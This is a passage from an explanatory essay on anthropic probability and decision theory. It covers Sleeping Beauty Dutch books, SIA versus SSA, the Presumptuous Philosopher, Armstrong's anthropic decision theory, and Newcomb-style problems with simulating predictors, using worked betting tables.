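If she buys every ticket, she loses 5 overall however the coin lands. On heads, she loses 15 and then gains 10. On tails, she gains 15 and then loses 10 twice. A halfer who follows CDT considers each ticket fairly priced, and would definitely buy it if it were slightly cheaper.

The bookmaker mustn't know more than Beauty does, since anyone can lose to a person who has already seen the coin. Hitchcock's bookmaker therefore sleeps, wakes and forgets when she does. One apparent Dutch book against thirders breaks this rule, because the bookmaker has to offer the second bet on Monday only. If Beauty knew that, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday, and she would refuse.

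Hitchcock's bets don't work on a halfer who follows EDT. On waking, she assumes that if the coin landed tails, she buys the ticket on both days. She sees a half chance of gaining 10 and a half chance of losing 20, so she refuses the ticket.

Rachael Briggs's *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010) extends this to all four pairings. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* restates Briggs's Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. The Dutch book begins on Sunday with a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. On each waking, Beauty can take a bet that loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. If she takes every bet, she again loses 5 whichever way the coin lands. The table shows how each pairing values the two waking bets. Where the value is zero, a tiny discount is enough to make Beauty accept.

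| | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with halfing | 0 | −7.5 |
| CDT with thirding | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| EDT with halfing | −5 | −5 |
| EDT with thirding | −10 | 0 |

Briggs proves that the two middle pairings are safe from every Dutch book of this kind. Let C be a halfer's credence in a possible world, N the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and X what one bet gains her there. Conitzer explains that someone with either pairing accepts a bet exactly when the sum of C × N × X over all worlds is positive. CDT with thirding includes N in the credence, and EDT with halfing includes it in the payoff. CDT with halfing leaves N out, and EDT with thirding includes it twice.

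So the bets count against two pairings, but they don't show which half of each is wrong. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* discusses Hitchcock's bets and rejects CDT for the problem to keep the halfer's credence. But *Bayesian Beauty* points out that if halfers shouldn't bet at the odds that match their credences, it becomes harder to explain what a credence is by how its owner would bet.

Briggs finds the same division when judging credences by their accuracy instead of by bets. Suppose Beauty's penalty on each waking is the square of the difference between her credence in tails and the truth, which is 1 if the coin landed tails and 0 if it landed heads. A credence of 2/3 minimises her expected total penalty over all her wakings, while a credence of 1/2 minimises her expected average penalty per waking. Briggs argues that causal reasoners should care about the total and evidential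 reasoners about the average, so this test alone doesn't settle which belief rule is right either.

### Rooms of different colours

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer drops this assumption and finds a Dutch book against anyone who follows EDT, whether they are a halfer or a thirder.

In this version, Beauty wakes on both days. A coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a ticket that pays 42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket that pays 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite".

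| | Second coin lands on "grey" | Second coin lands on "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket | +22 | −20 |
| Tickets in white or black rooms | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three of the four possible sequences of rooms include a white one, and each includes it once. Halfers and thirders therefore agree that the three are equally likely, so the probability of "opposite" is 2/3. Under CDT, the ticket is worth 2/3 of 33, or 22, so she refuses to pay 24. Under EDT, buying it is strong evidence that she also buys one in a black room. She would then gain 18 with probability 2/3 and lose 24 with probability 1/3, an average gain of 4, so she buys the ticket.

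Beauty's mistake is to count what she would win in a black room but ignore what she could lose there. Buying a ticket in a black room loses money only if the sequence is black followed by grey, which she has ruled out by seeing a white room. Conitzer suggests that a causal thirder would say EDT and halfing each contain an error, and that these errors cancel only when the wakings at which Beauty acts alike are also the ones she can't tell apart. That condition fails here, and since nobody disputes the credences, they contain no error that could cancel EDT's.

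Someone who follows EDT could deny that a choice in a white room is evidence about a choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible. If you saw Kim being kind to a person on her left, you would expect her to be kind to people on her right too. The bets still work if Beauty is only 99 per cent confident that she would make the same choice in both rooms. They also work without memory loss, on two psychological twins in separate rooms who share a bank account.

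This argument against EDT is stronger than Hitchcock's against halfing, because its result can't be attributed to a disputed credence. It also weakens the practical case for SSA, which depended on EDT. But the argument applies only when an act is evidence about similar acts. Conitzer accepts that it doesn't seem to apply when an act is evidence about a lesion or a predictor's forecast, and leaves open whether a version of EDT limited to those cases would be coherent.

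### Why a worse result may not refute a belief

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* denies that losing to a Dutch book shows that Beauty's beliefs are mistaken. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first of Briggs's bets, whichever belief rule she uses, and so avoid a sure loss. If she can't commit, she will wake with new credences and bet according to them. She is then no longer choosing from Sunday's point of view, and DiGiovanni sees no reason why she should act as if she were. The abstract of a 2023 talk at the University of Oxford's DPhil Seminar describes a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which CDT and EDT both permit a Dutch book, and argues that accepting the book is entirely rational.

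DiGiovanni also argues that your credences shouldn't depend on how you make decisions or whom you care about. The low-stakes case, with a 40 per cent chance of one simulation, shows how odd such dependence would be. A causal reasoner who chose beliefs by their payoffs would put the probability of being the simulation at 2/7. Without learning anything new about the predictor, they would have to lower it to 1/5 if they became convinced of EDT, then raise it back to 2/7 if they also became selfish.

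The best advance plan doesn't always favour halfing for someone who follows EDT. DiGiovanni adapts an example in which a fair coin decides whether one of ten people, picked at random, gets a red jacket or all ten do. Suppose everyone in red can take a bet that pays $6 if there is one jacket and costs $1 if there are ten. If everyone in red always accepts, the group loses $2 on average, so the best plan is to refuse. A halfer in red thinks the two cases equally likely. If your accepting raises each other person's chance of accepting by only 50 percentage points, it adds $5.50 to the group's expected loss if there are ten jackets, but $6 to its winnings if there is one. EDT with halfing then recommends the bet. CDT with SIA recommends refusing however closely the choices are linked, because the probability of ten jackets is 10/11 under SIA and CDT counts only the dollar you would lose yourself.

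One reader of the essay compared SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds the red before the blue and one that adds it after. Either recipe works, but someone who follows both and adds the red twice won't get purple. DiGiovanni replied that SIA and EDT serve different purposes, since SIA is about what is true and EDT is about what to do. The comparison works if the purpose of a credence is to set betting odds, but DiGiovanni denies that it is.

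Another reader pointed out that agents who can modify themselves would choose to stop updating on their own location, so eventually almost no one would still update that way. It would be strange if almost everyone had abandoned the correct rule. DiGiovanni answered that those agents would be bound by their predecessors' commitments, and that we aren't.

DiGiovanni's later essay *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) objects more generally to using verdicts about what to do to justify claims about how to decide. This criticism is fair to anyone who accepts SIA only because CDT needs it, because the theorem about stable plans gives no evidence that you are a simulation.

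### The Presumptuous Philosopher

If payoffs don't settle which belief rule is right, SIA has to be judged as a rule about evidence. Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher example then becomes a more serious objection to SIA. In it, a philosopher dismisses an experiment because SIA already favours the theory with more observers.

Olum (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Number of Possible Observers*, thinks the philosopher is right if the two theories were equally likely beforehand, but suggests that they might not have been. If a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse. You will also refuse an offer of ten million, so your trust must fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. Perhaps the prior probability of a theory should likewise fall as the size of the universe it describes increases.

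Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reply that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes. They describe a second case, in which the theories agree about the size of the universe but one has a trillion times as many observers in the same space. The physicists offer to pay the philosopher $1,000 if their test favours the crowded theory, provided the philosopher pays them $10,000 if it favours the other.

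1. Before the test, the theories are equally likely on all the physical evidence. SIA changes the odds to a trillion to one in favour of the crowded theory, so the philosopher accepts the bet.
2. The test favours the sparse theory, and the philosopher loses $10,000. Such a test misleads only once in a million times, so the odds fall by a factor of a million.
3. They are still a million to one in favour of the crowded theory, so the philosopher accepts the same bet on a second test.

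If the second test also favoured the sparse theory, and its errors were independent of the first's, the philosopher would then think the two theories about equally likely. Someone who started with even odds would have been almost certain of the sparse theory after one test.

Bostrom and Ćirković conclude that the philosopher is being foolish. But the best advance plan includes taking the first bet if every copy of the philosopher gets the same offer and they all care about the total winnings. If the crowded theory is true, a trillion times as many philosophers each win $1,000, which far outweighs the possible loss of $10,000 each for the few who exist otherwise. A bet can therefore belong to the best plan either because the theory is probably true or because more people would collect if it were. This is a serious weakness in the standard for someone who wants to know which theory is true.

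### Choosing a policy for every linked agent

A reasoner may not need the disputed credences. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) proposes making decisions using only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, what the agent wants, and the fact that its copies decide alike.

A "linking" is a limit on which combinations of choices a group of agents could make. It is self-confirming if the agents will make it true by believing it. For exact copies, "We will both choose the same" is self-confirming, but "We will choose differently" isn't, because copies who believed it would still reason in the same way and make the same choice. Under anthropic decision theory, you accept a self-confirming linking with any agent who would also accept it, and then choose whatever has the highest expected utility given that linking.

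Armstrong applies this to a Beauty who, each time she wakes, can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The most she should pay depends on what she wants.

| What Beauty cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| A cause outside herself, or the total welfare of her copies | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | £1/2 |
| Only herself, with identity based on physical continuity | £2/3 |
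| Only herself, with identity based on psychological continuity | £1/2 |

The first and third kinds of Beauty bet like thirders, and the other two bet like halfers. If a Beauty who cares about averages includes one outsider in the average, her price rises to £4/7, and with many outsiders it approaches £2/3. Enlarging SSA's reference class has a similar effect, but here the number of outsiders depends on whom she cares about, not on what she believes.

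Armstrong doesn't discuss predictors, but the method gives an answer in the low-stakes case. The real person and any simulation want the same payout and will choose alike. If they take one box, they gain $2,000 with probability 0.4 and lose $1,000 with probability 0.6. That is an average gain of $200, so they should take one box. If the chance of a simulation were 0.25, they should take two. Both answers match the best advance plan, and neither requires the person to assign a probability to being the simulation.

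For selfish choosers, the answer depends on what selfishness means. Suppose there are two possible choosers, A and B, who are equally likely to be the real one, and only the real one exists if the predictor doesn't simulate. If A values only A's own money, one-boxing is worth $100 more than two-boxing (0.4 × $1,000 − 0.6 × $500). If A also identifies with B whenever B is the only one who exists, the full $1,000 loss counts when there is no simulation, and one-boxing is worth $200 less than two-boxing (0.4 × $1,000 − 0.6 × $1,000).

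The method also makes the Presumptuous Philosopher less puzzling. In Armstrong's version, one theory implies a trillion trillion times as many observers as the other. A selfish philosopher bets at even odds, while one who cares about everyone's total winnings bets on the larger population at a trillion trillion to one, because that many times more people would win. Armstrong adds that SIA also gives even odds if only one such philosopher exists under either theory, because the other people in the larger population don't make that particular philosopher more likely to exist.

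This doesn't help someone who wants to keep CDT, because CDT gives no reason to accept the linking once the copies exist. Armstrong admits that one of the principles behind the method may build in evidential reasoning, though only selfish agents need that principle. When the copies share a goal, the method needs only two assumptions. The first is that an earlier self could have committed all the copies to a policy, and the second is that whether that self ever existed makes no difference to the choice. A causal reasoner who had planned ahead would accept the first but find the second much harder to accept, because CDT often gives different advice to people who have committed themselves and people who haven't.

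### Refusing to ask which copy you are

Perspective-based reasoning drops the disputed probabilities for a different reason. According to *Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT*, you know directly which person is you, and you can't explain that fact by treating yourself as a random draw from a group. On this view, there is no probability that you are a given copy. The essay also rejects the usual betting arguments, which are meant to show what you should believe but add up the winnings of everyone in your situation. Maximising that total is a different aim from maximising your own winnings.

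In Newcomb's problem, the essay distinguishes predicting a person from deciding as that person. If someone analyses you as a machine that will output one choice or another, you aren't making a decision within that analysis. If you are deciding, you can't also treat your choice as already predicted, and CDT's advice to take both boxes is correct. If you can commit beforehand, CDT recommends committing to take only one box.

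The essay doesn't cover simulations, which make its advice hard to apply. In the low-stakes case, the best advance plan for someone who can commit before the predictor acts is to take one box. Someone already facing the boxes would do better taking one box if they are simulated and both if they are real. They can't use CDT to compare these choices without a probability that they are simulated. Taking both boxes follows only if they can tell that they are the real person. A direct sense of being themselves isn't enough to tell, because a conscious simulation would have the same sense.

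### Credence multiplied by influence

Armstrong notes that someone who uses SSA and EDT generally acts like someone who uses SIA and CDT, so you can't infer either their beliefs or their decision theory from their actions. Your choice depends on how probable you think each world is, multiplied by how much you think your choice achieves there. If you double the odds of a world and halve how much you think your choice achieves in it, you will act as before.

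In the low-stakes case, for example, if the predictor simulates and both choosers take one box, they gain $2,000 together, or $1,000 each on average. The middle row describes an invented reasoner who multiplies both the odds of a simulation and the average gain by √2.

| | Credence that the predictor simulates | Gain credited to one-boxing if it does | Loss if it doesn't | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
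| CDT with SIA | 0.57 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $143 |
| Invented reasoner | 0.49 | $1,414 | $1,000 | $172 |
| EDT with SSA | 0.40 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $200 |

All three reasoners take one box here, and they would all switch to two boxes if the chance of a simulation fell below 1/3. Nobody would defend the middle reasoner's credence, but its choices are as good as the others'.

Suppose we first offer someone the boxes at the usual stakes, with a predictor that sorts people into categories instead of simulating them. If they take both boxes, they are probably following CDT, and their choice in the low-stakes case then shows whether they use SIA or SSA. This works only if they think about influence in the same way in both problems. Someone might believe, for example, that their choice settles what an exact copy does but has no effect on a statistical forecast.

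A more direct test is to tell the reasoner which copy they are before they bet. Only one person then has that evidence, so CDT and EDT value the bet equally. Conitzer mentions a Dutch book by Kai Draper and Joel Pust that does this by telling Beauty it is Monday. It works on halfers like Lewis, whichever decision theory they follow.

The same approach works with the predictor. Before the predictor acts, a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it runs a simulation is 40 cents. Suppose the real person buys one and later learns for certain that they are real. Under SIA, the ticket is still worth 40 cents. Under SSA, if the reference class is everyone who faces the boxes, being real has a weight of 0.2 with a simulation and 0.6 without one, so the ticket is now worth only 25 cents. A real person who sells it at that price loses 15 cents whatever the predictor did.

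A halfer can avoid this result by using the narrowest reference class and reassessing it whenever the evidence changes. Someone who knows that they are real is then the only member of their class, and the ticket is worth 40 cents again. Philosophers call this position double-halfing, because Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2 even after she learns that it is Monday. The test therefore counts against Lewis's version of halfing without relying on a decision theory, but it can't distinguish between double-halfing and SIA.
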